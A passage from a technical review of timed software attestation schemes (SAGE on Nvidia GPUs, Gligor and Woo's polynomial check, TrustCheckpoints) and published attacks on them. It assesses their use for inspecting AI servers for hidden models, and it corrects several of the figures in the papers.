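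The verification function starts 221,184 threads, enough to fill every multiprocessor. Each thread gets 32 registers, which uses up all the registers the chip has. Extra code that needs registers pushes some of the checksum's values into slower memory, where an access takes 30 cycles instead of 4. Each thread then repeats a loop:

1. Read a word of the verification function from an address that depends on the checksum so far.
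2. Add the word to the checksum.
3. Do a long series of shifts and additions on the registers.
4. Overwrite part of an upcoming instruction with a value taken from the checksum, then run that instruction.

The third step keeps the processor busy during memory reads. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and a cheater could use an idle processor to do other work in that time. Each multiprocessor has 64 warps and can run four of them in any cycle, so the other warps can fill a wait that lasts at most 15 times as long as each warp's useful work. For a 250-cycle wait, each warp needs at least 17 useful instructions per read.

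The filler work must also resist shortcuts. Adding a number to a copy of itself shifted left by one bit triples it. Doing this twice multiplies the number by nine, which a cheater could do in a single step. Ivanov and colleagues alternate left shifts with right shifts, which discard bits and so are harder to merge. They expect that some long sequences still have shortcuts, so they break these sequences up with memory reads.

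The fourth step defends against memory copy attacks, in which a cheater runs one copy of the code and computes the checksum over another. SAGE changes an instruction in its own code as it runs. That instruction shifts the checksum by an amount that depends on the instruction's current value, so the result is right only if the GPU executes the updated instruction. The cheater therefore has to update both copies, which takes extra time in every round. Adding the program's location to the checksum would not stop the attack, because a modified copy could supply the expected address as a constant.

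Much of the engineering went into making the checksum fast. Nvidia publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out the format by decoding existing programs and wrote a tool to generate their own. The resulting checksum ran about 230% faster than the same routine processed by Nvidia's assembler at its highest optimisation setting. If they had timed the slower version, a cheater with better tools could have run the checksum with plenty of time to spare.

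### From the checksum to the user's program

A checksum shows that the verification function was running when it computed the answer. The verifier still has to send work to that function without letting malware on the server take its place. To do this, SAGE adapts SAKE, a sensor protocol that uses the checksum as a short-lived password.

The verifier chooses a random number *a* and computes *v*₀ = *g*^*a* mod *p*, where *g* and *p* are public. It hashes *v*₀ to get *v*₁, hashes *v*₁ to get *v*₂, and sends *v*₂ as the challenge. The GPU computes the checksum, combines it with a random number of its own, hashes the result into a similar chain, and returns the last link with a fingerprint keyed by the checksum. If this reply arrives in time, the verifier concludes that it came from the genuine function, since nobody else could yet know the checksum. The two sides then reveal the earlier links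 of their chains, which confirm that each later message comes from the same party as the first. During this exchange they also send each other *g*^*a* and the GPU's own *g*^*b*, from which both can compute *g*^(*ab*) as a shared key. An eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute this key from the messages.

The GPU needs random numbers that a cheater cannot predict. It gets them by letting many threads write to the same memory locations at once, so the outcome depends on tiny differences in timing. Producing 256 random bits takes about 8 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues checked the key exchange with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, and it passed, assuming the checksum is a short-lived secret.

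After this exchange, the GPU accepts only commands that carry proof of the key. The verification function launches the user's program itself, so no other program can start in between, and the verifier can encrypt the code and data it sends. Programs that ran for more than about 14 milliseconds took less than 5% longer than normal. The protection ends when the program finishes, so the verifier must repeat the whole procedure before running another. Ivanov and colleagues also require users to write programs that occupy the entire GPU, because malware could otherwise use any part left free.

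### The four experiments

The experiments used an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. The verifier must compute each checksum on an ordinary processor to know the right answer. The last column shows how long this took on an AMD and an Intel processor.

| Experiment | Self-modifying code | Loop | Mean run time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Checking time, AMD and Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
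| 1. Reference version | No | 428 instructions, 100,000 times | 494.1 ms | 99% | 21.6 s and 102 s |
| 2. One instruction added | No | 429 instructions, 100,000 times | 497.7 ms | 98% | 21.6 s and 102 s |
| 3. Full design | Yes | 8,342 instructions, 1,000 times | 130.9 ms | 75% | 10 s and 47 s |
| 4. Full design with an inner loop | Yes | As in 3, with 5,000 inner rounds of 216 instructions each time | 12.4 s | 100% | 8 min and 39 min |

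In the first two experiments, Ivanov and colleagues tested whether the verifier would detect a single added instruction. Honest run times had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. They set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 496.4 milliseconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would exceed it. They then added one instruction that does nothing. The shortest time they report from 100 runs of this version was 496.6 milliseconds, and they concluded that it is "impossible" to insert an instruction undetected.

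The test is too small to establish the 0.2-millisecond margin. Even if none of 100 runs beat the limit, the true rate of such runs could still be as high as 3%. The added instruction also caused an unusually long delay: one more instruction in a loop of 428 should add about 1.2 milliseconds, but this one added 3.6. With the expected delay, the average run would have taken 495.3 milliseconds and passed. In Pioneer, the delay from an extra instruction depended on where it was placed, and a cheater would look for the place that adds the least. A longer run would help the verifier, because the cheater's delay grows with every round while random variation should grow more slowly.

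A more serious limitation is that this test showed sensitive timing using the version without self-modifying code. That version has no protection against a cheater who runs one copy of the code and computes the checksum over another, which is the attack the timing is supposed to expose.

The full design loses speed because it has to clear the GPU's instruction cache. Changing an instruction in memory has no effect while the GPU still holds the old version in that cache. On the A100, the only way Ivanov and colleagues found to clear it was to overflow it, so they lengthened the loop to 8,342 instructions, slightly more than the cache's 128 kilobytes. The GPU then spent much of its time waiting for instructions to load and ran at 75% of its peak, which left the kind of idle capacity that Pioneer tried to eliminate. The longer loop also makes an added instruction harder to detect, because one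 extra instruction out of 8,342 would add only about 0.016 milliseconds to the run. If run times varied by the same proportion as in the first experiment, the random variation would be about fifteen times larger than this delay. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the longer loop limits the time difference, but they did not run the added-instruction test on this version.

The fourth experiment fills the idle time with an inner loop and reaches 100% of peak speed, but the instructions outside that loop then make up less than 1% of the work. Checking the answer took 8 minutes on the AMD processor and 39 minutes on the Intel one. The SAGE paper describes the approach as too slow to be practical and suggests that Nvidia could fix the problem with an instruction that clears the cache. No published version of SAGE has shown both sensitive timing and protection against copies.

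The checksum may also not be the fastest possible. In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues argued that nobody could optimise it further because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed. But a GPU can run at peak speed while doing work that a better algorithm would avoid. They dropped this argument in the conference version and suggested applying Gligor and Woo's method to get provable guarantees.

### How much code the checksum covers

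Because the checksum picks addresses at random, it can miss some. Ivanov and colleagues estimate the chance that it never reads a particular word as

(1 − 1/*n*)^*r*

where *n* is the number of words and *r* the number of reads. The preprint sets *n* to 524,288 and *r* to 100,000, and prints the answer as 0.082, which it describes as negligible. The formula actually gives 0.826, so the checksum would miss a given word more often than not. The conference version raises *r* to 2,500,000 and prints 0.0085, which matches the formula. That would still leave about 4,450 words unread on average. None of the four experiments used that many rounds. At the speed of the first experiment, they would take the GPU about 12 seconds, and the AMD processor would need about nine minutes to check the result.

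The real coverage is probably much better than either figure. Elsewhere in both versions, 524,288 is the region's size in bytes, which is only 131,072 four-byte words. With that *n*, the chance that 2,500,000 reads miss a given word is about five in a billion. The formula also counts only one read per round, but every thread has its own pointer into the region. If the 221,184 threads read independently, even the 1,000 rounds of the third experiment would read each word more than a thousand times on average. So the checksum very likely covers its whole region, although the published calculation does not show this.

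### What SAGE shows about hidden data

The region is 512 kilobytes, about one byte in every 76,000 of the GPU's 40 gigabytes. It holds the verification function, padded with pseudo-random values. The procedure does not check the rest of the memory. A 20-gigabyte model could stay there throughout the check without changing the checksum or slowing it down. The time limit detects extra work, and a stored model does no work until something runs it.

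Ivanov and colleagues describe a root of trust in Gligor and Woo's "all and only" terms, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that the approved code was running on the GPU when the answer came back. Weaknesses in the timing tests limit even that claim. Ivanov and colleagues consider SWATT, which does check the whole memory, too slow for systems with large memories.

Unchecked GPU memory can also hold a program. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's GPUs do not mark memory as non-executable, so a program can write data to ordinary memory and then run it as code. A hidden program would still need some way to start, and SAGE tries to prevent that by accepting only authenticated commands. This works only if the software and firmware that deliver commands to the chip are trustworthy.

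Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, also note that SAGE checks a program when it loads and guarantees little about its behaviour afterwards. They cite an attack by Guo and colleagues in which too much input overflows a program's working memory and overwrites a return address, making the GPU run other instructions. The attack doesn't modify the program, so a check at loading time finds nothing wrong. An operator who supplies the inputs to an approved program might use such a bug to take it over after it passes the check. WarpGuard records the path a program takes through its code and compares it with the permitted paths, and it detected a reproduction of Guo and colleagues' attack on a small Nvidia computer for robots. But it depends on the operating system and the GPU driver being trustworthy, and an AI company under inspection controls both.

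### What SAGE takes for granted

SAGE's guarantees depend on a list of assumptions, some of which differ between the two versions:

- Intel's SGX enclave is secure, including against physical attacks on the processor.
- The GPU's driver and runtime software are honest. The preprint states this outright. The conference version leaves them off its list of trusted components but adds the GPU's firmware. Both versions trust the processor's firmware.
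- The verifier knows the exact hardware, including the GPU's model, number of cores, memory architecture and clock speed.
- Nobody has altered the GPU chip, and the attacker does not use undocumented features of it.
- In a server with several GPUs, the verifier starts with the fastest and works down, keeping the ones it has checked under control so that they cannot compute answers for the rest. The time limit has to rule out help from GPUs elsewhere.

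The conference version considers only remote attackers and assumes the verifier learns the hardware configuration from the machine's owner or a trusted cloud provider. In an inspection, the owner is the prover, so the verifier would be relying on the party it is checking for that information.

An added instruction slowed the reference version by 0.7%, so an operator could hide the slowdown by running the chip 1% faster than the verifier believed. Seshadri and colleagues had to assume that nobody had sped up their processor. Timing may help to identify the hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses small differences in memory timing between individual GPUs to recognise a particular chip, but recognising a chip does not determine how fast its owner runs it.

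SAGE needs no secret key in the GPU, but it relies on an enclave, a protected component in the server's processor. It is therefore software-only for the GPU but not for the whole server, and the verifier must trust the processor's manufacturer. A verifier who distrusts Nvidia because the prover is American has the same reason to distrust Intel. Nvidia's engineers would also know about any undocumented features, which Ivanov and colleagues exclude because they consider preventing their misuse the manufacturer's responsibility.

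The driver is another weak point. SAGE protects the user's data by reserving GPU memory that Nvidia's CUDA programming platform is supposed to keep out of reach of the runtime and driver. But Ivanov and colleagues also assume the attacker can access GPU memory directly over the connection to the server's processor, and they do not explain how the reserved memory is protected from such access.

SAGE's developers suggest using it alongside Nvidia's hardware attestation, and argue that the guarantees would hold as long as either method was secure. The two methods complement each other to some extent. The signed report that Gu and colleagues describe identifies the GPU's firmware and driver versions, which SAGE trusts without checking, while SAGE adds evidence about the code running on the chip. But if the signature were forged, SAGE could not independently show that the firmware was genuine.

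## Proofs that rest on space and time limits

SAGE's checksum covered only 512 kilobytes of a GPU, and its developers could not prove that it was the fastest possible. Gligor and Woo, working with ordinary processors, tried to overcome both limitations. Their check covers a device's whole working memory and its registers, and they set out to prove how much time and memory any program needs to answer correctly. Their "all and only" root of trust is the definition in this literature that comes closest to "holds nothing hidden".

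Unlike an erasure proof, Gligor and Woo's check runs on memory that already holds the approved code, which the adversary may know in advance. The counting argument for random fills does not apply to predictable content, so the guarantee has to come from limits on space and time.

### What "unconditional" means

Gligor and Woo call a solution unconditional if it depends only on physical randomness and the ability to collect it. Their check uses no ciphers, secret keys or trusted hardware module, and it sets no limit on the adversary's computing power. Its random numbers must come from a physical source, such as a quantum generator. Software generators expand a short seed, which an adversary with unlimited computing power could work out and use to predict later challenges.

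The check works as follows:

1. The verifier, a separate device with a direct connection to the machine, asks the machine's boot loader to fill the memory with chosen content. This includes code that switches off interrupts and caches, the program that will answer the challenge, and constants for all the unused space. The boot loader may itself be infected.
2. The verifier sends random numbers *r*₀, …, *r*_(*k*−1) and *x*, and starts a clock. The machine loads them into its general-purpose registers, and the verifier chooses *k* so that none of these registers stays free.
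3. The machine combines the random numbers with everything in its memory and special registers to produce a single number.
4. The verifier compares the number and the time with results from a clean copy or a simulator of the machine.

### The polynomial

Let the memory hold the words *v*₀ to *v*_d, and let *p* be a large prime. The machine first computes a mask for each word:

*s*_i = *r*₀ + *r*₁(*i*+1) + … + *r*_(*k*−1)(*i*+1)^(*k*−1) mod *p*

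It then combines each word with its mask by XOR (written ⊕) and uses the results as the coefficients of a polynomial:

*H*(*v*) = (*v*₀ ⊕ *s*₀) + (*v*₁ ⊕ *s*₁)*x* + … + (*v*_d ⊕ *s*_d)*x*^*d* mod *p*

Any *k* of the masks behave like independent random numbers. Without masks, a word containing zero would add nothing to the sum, and a cheater could skip it.

*Horner's rule* evaluates a polynomial without computing the powers of *x* separately. It starts with the coefficient of the highest power, then repeatedly multiplies by *x* and adds the next coefficient. For example, it computes 8*x*² + 5*x* + 3 as (8*x* + 5)*x* + 3.

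In a small example, a machine has three words of memory, 6, 2 and 1, with *p* = 13 and *k* = 2. The verifier sends *r*₀ = 3, *r*₁ = 2 and *x* = 4. The masks are 5, 7 and 9, and XOR turns the three words into 3, 5 and 8. Horner's rule starts with 8. Then 8 × 4 + 5 = 37, which leaves 11 after division by 13, and 11 × 4 + 3 = 47, which leaves 8, the correct answer. If malware had changed the middle word from 2 to 3, its coefficient would be 4 instead of 5, and the answer would be 4.

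### Why extra code has nowhere to go

Malware that stays in memory displaces a word the polynomial needs, and getting that word from elsewhere takes extra instructions. Malware that uses a register displaces one of the random numbers. If the honest program already uses the least possible time and memory, any extra instruction makes the answer late.

The polynomial also covers the machine's settings, since its inputs include the instructions that switch off interrupts and the special registers that record their effect. Skipping those instructions would change the answer, so malware cannot secretly schedule an interrupt to fire after the check.

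Gligor and Woo work with an idealised computer, the *concrete Word Random Access Machine* (cWRAM). Its words have a fixed length, and it has the usual integer, logic, memory and branching instructions, each of which takes at most two inputs and one unit of time. On this machine the program needs *k* + 22 words, 14 for instructions and *k* + 8 for data. They prove that an adversary who uses less memory or less time gives the right answer with probability at most 3/*p*.

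If a system has *c* devices, such as processors and disk controllers, the verifier checks them all at once so that none can help another. By the theorem, the chance that malware survives is then at most 9*c*/*p*. For 16 devices with 32-bit words, that is less than one in eight million, and a second run squares this bound. Because *p* must be smaller than the largest value a word can hold, the polynomial does not cover every bit. The verifier therefore finishes with an ordinary randomised hash of the full words, which needs no time limit because the machine is by then free of malware.

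Two of the published figures are wrong, including the minimum time, which Gligor and Woo give as (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* instructions. The program's outer loop processes one word per step, and its inner loop computes that word's mask. Each step takes six instructions for the outer loop, two to fetch and mask the word, and 6(*k* − 1) for the inner loop, so the total is about (6*k* + 2)*d*. Gligor and Woo multiplied the instruction counts of the two loops instead of adding them. Their own timings fit the sum. With *k* = 64, each step took about 60 times as long as a step without masks, while their formula implies 380 times. The honest program therefore finishes in about a sixth of the published minimum time. The verifier can still set its time limit by timing the program on a clean machine, but the proof that no program is faster does not hold as printed.

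The 3/*p* figure is too low. The polynomials for two different memory contents can agree at up to *d* values of *x*, so the standard bound on the chance that a change goes unnoticed is *d*/*p*. In the example with *p* = 13, if the memory has seven words and malware flips the lowest bit of the first and last, the answer stays the same for six of the 13 possible values of *x*, twice as many as 3/*p* implies. For Gligor and Woo's test board, with 512 megabytes of memory and 32-bit words, *d*/*p* is about one in 32. Repeating the check lowers the bound quickly, and 64-bit words would bring it below one in a hundred billion.

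### From the model to real processors

Real instructions take different amounts of time, and Gligor's *What’s Necessary to Establish Malware Freedom Unconditionally?* describes how malware could exploit this. A program for Horner's rule is short but slow if it uses a division instruction, and longer but faster if it uses only multiplications. On one x86 processor, the short version took 12.4 clock cycles per byte and the long one took 3.69. If the verifier asks for the short version, malware can install the long one, leave out the few bytes that no longer fit, and use the time it saves to fetch them from disk.

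Gligor's remedy is to include the program's own code in the words the polynomial reads, so that each version gives a different answer. The verifier still has to choose the fastest version for a particular chip. Gligor suggests finding it with an automated search, but failing to find a faster version is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

The model also omits floating-point instructions, on the grounds that they are slower than integer ones when each step depends on the last. A bigger omission for accelerators is parallel work within a single device. Horner's rule evaluates the polynomial one step at a time, but two processors could split the work, with one adding up the terms with even powers of *x* and the other adding up the rest. Gligor's procedure avoids the problem by shutting down all but one processor core, along with auxiliary devices such as GPUs. Gligor and Woo's version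 for several processors keeps each one busy with its own section of memory. They leave GPUs out because malware in a GPU cannot survive a power-off. That is reasonable for an infected laptop, but an inspector of an AI server would be switching off the chips that need checking.

Gligor and Woo's experiments measured only speed. On a board with a 1 GHz ARM processor, they put the time for a full check with *k* = 64 at close to 700 seconds, about 6% less than the fastest run of Pioneer's checksum on the same hardware. Turning off both caches slowed the calculation 53-fold, which shows how much malware might gain by loading data into a cache before the clock starts. Soon after publishing the scheme, Gligor told an interviewer that the work was still theoretical and that the next step was to try it on simple microcontrollers. He said laptops are harder because only manufacturers and some government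 agencies know the specifications of some laptop parts.

### TrustCheckpoints

Doku and Dinda built the first working version on a RockPro64, a small board with an ARM Cortex-A53 processor. The owner records a checkpoint, a snapshot of a clean board's registers and memory. To check a board later, the verifier makes it restore the checkpoint and evaluate the polynomial over its 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. A separate microcontroller times the answer.

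The program reads this memory 500 times, in an order that depends on the challenge. On each pass, malware hiding there would have to fetch the displaced data from slower memory outside the chip, then put itself back. A single swap takes only microseconds, but the delay accumulates over 500 passes.

Doku and Dinda ran the check 50 times on a clean board and 50 times with each of two simulated attacks. Clean runs took about 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Each attack swapped one word per pass, the least that single-instruction malware would need. Swapping with the board's main memory added about 4 milliseconds. Swapping with the faster addresses for input and output devices added about 1 millisecond, which is more than five standard deviations of the clean runs.

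They tried three statistical rules for flagging suspicious runs. None of the rules missed an attack. Two raised no false alarms, and the third flagged 9% of honest runs in the input-output test but none in the main-memory test. These rates are rough. Zero false alarms in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and 50 runs cannot produce a rate of exactly 9%. The third rule should also have given the same rate in both tests if the tests used the same honest runs.

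A more important limitation is that the simulated attacks kept the official routine and only added work to it. A routine 0.01% faster would hide the 1-millisecond delay. Doku and Dinda argue that no faster routine exists, because each step needs the previous step's result, which also determines the next memory address. But in their published algorithm, the addresses and masks depend only on the challenge and the step number, so a processor could prepare several at once. They did not test whether this would save time.

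### The conditions behind "unconditional"

The word refers to secrets, trusted modules and computing power. TrustCheckpoints still depends on several physical conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with the external timer, and the delay on its connection hardly varies.
- The processor's clock speed stays fixed during the check.
- Every peripheral that can write directly to memory is trustworthy or verifiably switched off.
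- The verifier has reference timings from a clean device with the same specifications.
- Nobody has altered the hardware.

An owner checking its own device for malware can arrange all of this, but in an inspection the operator has already controlled the clock, peripherals and hardware. To guard against a faster clock, Gligor takes the reference timings at the highest speed the processor allows. This stops malware, but not an operator who modifies the hardware to exceed that speed. Doku and Dinda list hardware implants among the things that timing can reveal, but their threat model rules out any change to the hardware.

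They also write that precise timing "ultimately demands minimal hardware support", including a way to lock the clock and a connection with far less timing variation. They want the designs for this hardware to be open to audit, and they acknowledge that the approach shifts trust to the chip's designer and manufacturer. A verifier who chose software because it distrusts the manufacturer would still have to trust the manufacturer.

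Gligor regards the need for correct specifications as "a fact of life" for any security method, not just this one. That is fair, but it does not help an inspector who, like SAGE's developers, cannot get full specifications from the manufacturer.

### How much memory the check covers

Besides the 192 kilobytes, the board has 4 gigabytes of main memory. Doku and Dinda extend the check in two ways. The quick method stores a hash of the full checkpoint in the on-chip memory. Once that memory passes the check, its code uses the hash to check the checkpoint in main memory and overwrites everything unused with zeros. This step is not unconditional, because an adversary with unlimited computing power could find a different checkpoint with the same hash.

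The slow method evaluates the polynomial over the entire memory, which takes about 28 minutes per pass. Doku and Dinda tested it against an attack that read and wrote 512 bytes of flash storage, which added about 3.6 seconds. They report a difference of more than 200 standard deviations, but one of their two statistical tests gave a *p*-value of 0.097, above the usual threshold for significance. A small number of runs could explain both results, but they do not say how many they did.

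The paper describes full scans as too slow for frequent use and recommends regular checks of critical regions, such as the operating system's core, with occasional scans of everything. A model hidden outside those regions could stay there between full scans. Planned future work includes investigating chips that do some of the computing inside memory, to speed up checks of larger memories, and strengthening the scheme's security with functions whose running time depends on memory bandwidth.

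An accelerator has far more memory than this board. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of HBM for each Blackwell Ultra GPU, about 1.5 million times the region in the main experiment and about 70 times the memory in the 28-minute scan. It lists 13.4 terabytes for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the previous generation.

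## Published attacks and the replies to them

Timed checks depend on assumptions about the device, and since 2004 researchers have published attacks on most of them. Designers could repair some of the weaknesses, but others reappeared in later schemes.

### Side effects as proof of identity

In 2003 Rick Kennell and Leah Jamieson of Purdue University proposed the *genuinity test*, which was supposed to show that a distant computer is real hardware running the expected software. Like SWATT, it builds a checksum by reading memory in a pseudo-random order. It also mixes in side effects of running on a particular processor, such as which code is in the cache, or how often the processor fails to find an address in its table of recently used memory pages. A cheater who simulated the processor would have to simulate these details too, which would make the answer late.

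Shankar, Chew and Tygar attacked the test a year later in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*. Only one of the 22 blocks of code in the published example looked at the cache. They replaced that block with code that hid its own presence and slowed the test only slightly.

Kennell and Jamieson (2004) replied in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests* that the attackers had used the wrong machine. The example was written for an Intel Pentium. Shankar and colleagues had no Pentium available and used a Pentium 4, where they included only two side effects, page-table misses and the number of branches. On a real Pentium, the cache contents change as the test runs, so the attack would have to track them, which takes storage and time. Kennell and Jamieson added that every test is a unique arrangement of code, which an attacker would have to analyse while being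 timed.

These are fair objections, but neither side reported trying the attack on a Pentium, and Kennell and Jamieson did not estimate how long an automated analysis would take.

The complexity that hinders a simulator also makes it harder for the verifier to work out the correct answer. Kennell and Jamieson's simulator left out branch prediction (the processor's guesses about which instructions come next) because including it was "harder than it was worth". They recommend computing the expected answers on computers already known to be genuine, starting with one that is physically secure. Their test can therefore extend trust from one genuine machine to others of the same type, but something else must guarantee that the first machine is genuine.

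SWATT's designers raised a simpler objection to Kennell and Jamieson's checksum, saying that an attacker could change any number of memory locations and escape detection half the time. Flipping the highest bit of a 32-bit word changes a 32-bit running sum by 2^31, and two such changes cancel out, so the sum stays correct whenever the checksum reads altered words an even number of times. Kennell and Jamieson answered that their checksum adds single bytes, so it does not have this flaw.

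### Code as data and code as instructions

Pioneer's implementation did not stop attacks that manipulate address translation so that the checksum reads a clean copy of the code while the processor runs a modified one. Wurster and colleagues described such an attack in 2005. The malware does not have to check each address, as it would against SWATT, because every read returns the expected value. Giffin and colleagues showed that self-modifying code can defeat the attack, and SAGE later adopted this defence on GPUs.

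### Spare space in a full memory

By 2009, the two main approaches to checking sensors were to set a tight time limit, as SWATT did, or to rely on the device having no free space for malicious code. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues attacked both in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009), and ran all their attacks on ordinary commercial sensors.

One of their attacks frees space by compression. A verifier can fill a sensor's unused memory with random data, which can't be compressed, but the approved program can be, because programs contain a lot of repetition. If the toy machine's 100-location program compresses to 80 locations, the other 20 are free for malware. The malware then has to decompress the program to answer the challenge, which takes time. For this reason, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation considered the attack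 irrelevant to their own timed system. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, they point out that the attackers admitted a change in timing would reveal it. Compression is therefore mainly a threat to schemes that have no tight time limit.

The other general attack, *return-oriented programming*, leaves the code unchanged. When a program finishes a subroutine, it looks up the address it should return to in data memory. An attacker who rewrites these addresses can make the processor jump between fragments of the approved program in an order the attacker chooses. The checksum is still correct because the code has not changed. Many schemes leave data memory out of the checksum because it changes as the device runs and the verifier cannot know what it should contain.

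Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of SWATT's four designers, published a refutation in 2010. Kovah and colleagues cite it for the point that software attestation is mainly designed to establish whether code is intact. The return-oriented attack does not defeat attestation by that standard, because it leaves the code unchanged. But a verifier also needs to know what the machine does, and on that question the later evidence favours the attackers. The MITRE team, which belonged to neither side, asked outsiders to try to break its checksum, and one of them independently devised a simpler version of the return-address attack. The team then added two return addresses to the checksum and warned that schemes without such a measure remain vulnerable.

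It is harder to say who was right about the attacks on particular schemes. Castelluccia and colleagues attacked SWATT and schemes based on ICE (Indisputable Code Execution), a checksum that SWATT's designers used in SCUBA, a system for updating software on sensors. They argued that both would be difficult to fix. They ran their attacks on real sensors, so the evidence is better than for the attack on the genuinity test. But an attack on the details of one checksum is weak evidence about another.

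One defense against the return-address attack is to check data memory too. *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2014) describes a general scheme in which the verifier first overwrites the device's data memory with random noise, then times a checksum over the data and the program together. This leaves no room for the rewritten addresses. Daniele Perito, a co-author of the attack paper, went further a year after it appeared. His erasure protocol with Tsudik overwrites the program as well, which leaves nothing to compress.

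Neither method suits a computer in use. Kovah and colleagues did not think a verifier could check the memory that running programs fill on a desktop PC, because the verifier has no list of what should be there. They also estimated that Jakobsson and Johansson's scheme, designed for phones, would take tens of seconds on a desktop's larger memory. They wanted a check of about a tenth of a second, short enough that the user would not notice. A verifier who can take a machine out of service could wait much longer.

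### The search for the fastest checksum

Asokan and Paverd say that one of the main limitations of software attestation is the difficulty of proving that a checksum is the fastest possible. Designers have kept revising their routines as new attacks appear. The MITRE team's version, its sixth in about two years, built on Pioneer and added the processor's debugging settings and the return addresses to the checksum. When Yan and colleagues described an attack that exploited the processor's ability to work on several instructions at once, the team said it would add their remedy to its routine.

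Kovah and colleagues tested whether timing would still work on an ordinary office network. They installed their system, Checkmate, on 31 identical Dell PCs running Windows XP, and timed it from a server ten network links away, across six switches and three routers. A run on an untampered PC took about 111 milliseconds.

They then attacked their own system. Windows can load the checking program at a different address after each restart, so the PC has to report the address to the verifier, and a cheater can report the address of a clean copy instead. This attack used 14 instructions at a point where the honest routine used 5, but it slowed the run by only 1.7%, about 2 milliseconds. The delay was still easy to detect, because the standard deviation of honest run times was at most 0.14 milliseconds on all but one of the PCs.

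That result is better evidence for timing checks than Pioneer's tests, which used far fewer machines. But it covers only one attack, and the margin was small. The nine extra instructions added only about two clock cycles to a round of about 130. Kovah and colleagues tried other versions of the attack without improving on it, but they could not guarantee that either the attack or the checksum was as fast as possible. They thought it unreasonable to expect security companies to master every processor design, and hoped that chip manufacturers would help produce a reference routine for each one. A verifier who distrusts the manufacturer could not rely on such a routine.

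A few honest runs also fell outside the limits, up to 9 out of 190 in the published comparisons. These never occurred more than twice in a row, so the proposed solution was for the server to raise an alarm only after a longer streak. This is sensible for an office PC that answers a challenge every few seconds or minutes, but an inspector would have to repeat the check many times to get the same benefit.

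Schellekens and colleagues had proposed timing the checksum with the clock in each PC's Trusted Platform Module, but never built the system. Kovah and colleagues built it, partly because variable network delays make software timing impractical over long distances. The modules in 32 PCs counted different numbers of ticks for the same calculation, even though they were all the same model. The verifier would therefore need a separate reference time for each machine, taken while that machine was known to be clean. One module's readings varied much more than they had in earlier experiments, and the team's only explanation was that heavy use had worn it out.

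### Malware that hides during the check

Kovah and colleagues concluded that most general attacks on timed checks, including those that manipulate address translation or return addresses, are *time-of-check, time-of-use* attacks, in which the malware hides while the check runs and takes control again afterwards. To be sure of success, the attacker needs warning that a check is about to start, an unchecked place for the malware to hide, and a way for it to return soon after the check ends.

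The team built such an attack against its own system, using an ordinary Windows feature to schedule the malware's return, and the checksum never detected it. They called it "a losing game" to keep extending the checksum to cover every way malware could return.

They considered how to take away each of the attacker's three advantages:

- **Warning.** Malware can intercept the request for a check, so a program that checks itself cannot take the malware by surprise. Sending the device new checking code each time might help, if the malware could not analyse it quickly enough.
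- **A place to wait.** Checking all of memory works only if the verifier can isolate and control all of it.
- **A way back.** Several processor cores could run overlapping checks that end at unpredictable times, so that malware returning after one check would risk detection by another.

The team had not yet built the overlapping checks. Gligor and Woo's later scheme tries to remove the attacker's place to wait.

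### Conditions for a proof

Most of the repairs described so far responded to one attack and gave no assurance about later ones. In 2013, Armknecht and colleagues developed a formal framework for software attestation and derived conditions sufficient for a proof of security. Cryptographic security proofs usually assume that the adversary lacks some secret, but in software attestation the device has no secret to protect. The cheater can have all the information on the device, but has limited time and memory.

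Li and colleagues followed with a framework meant for checking real schemes. They call a scheme ⟨ε, μ⟩-secure if a device passes with probability at most ε whenever at least a fraction μ of the memory being checked differs from the approved contents. For example, if μ is 1% and ε is 0.1%, malware that changes 1% of that memory has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. The definition gives no guarantee about smaller changes.

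In the threat model, a cheater can recompute missing data, store answers in advance or get them from an outside computer. The scheme is only as secure as its defence against the most effective of these attacks, and it must also meet several basic conditions.

One of these conditions is that the checksum must be able to reach every address, and a generator that looks random can easily fail it. Suppose the checksum turns each 32-bit number into a 32-bit address with a hash function. Some addresses come up several times and others never do. With *N* possible numbers and *N* addresses, the chance that a particular address never comes up is

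(1 − 1/*N*)^*N* ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a generator of this kind reached only 64% of the addresses. A cheater could work out the remaining addresses in advance and keep malware there, because the checksum would never read them.

The solution is a generator that produces every possible value before repeating any. ICE uses the rule

*x* ← *x* + (*x*² OR 5)

where OR combines two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever either has a 1. With four-bit numbers, which wrap around after 15, the sequence begins 0, 5, 2, 7, 12 and passes through all 16 values before returning to 0. The checksum also has to run long enough to use the whole sequence, and it has to keep all the registers busy in an order that the cheater cannot predict.

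Li and colleagues also consider a cheater who computes the answers to many challenges in advance. In the MITRE system, the challenge was a 32-bit random number and each answer was 24 bytes long, so a table of answers to all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible challenges would fill about 100 gigabytes. Kovah and colleagues accepted this risk because the table would not fit on a typical office PC, and because the cheater would have to recompute it whenever Windows loaded the program at a new address. Both reasons depend on the machine, so a server that had more memory and always loaded the program at the same address would need a longer challenge.

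Li and colleagues applied their conditions to SWATT, SCUBA and VIPER (a scheme for checking the firmware of peripheral devices) and found four previously unreported potential vulnerabilities.

However, Li and colleagues make some difficult assumptions in their framework. They assume that the official routine is the fastest possible, that nobody has changed the hardware, and that the verifier controls its connection to the device, since the scheme would be "trivially broken" if an accomplice could answer in the device's place. Their conditions help catch design mistakes but cannot show that a checksum is optimal on a real processor.

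### How much outside testing there has been

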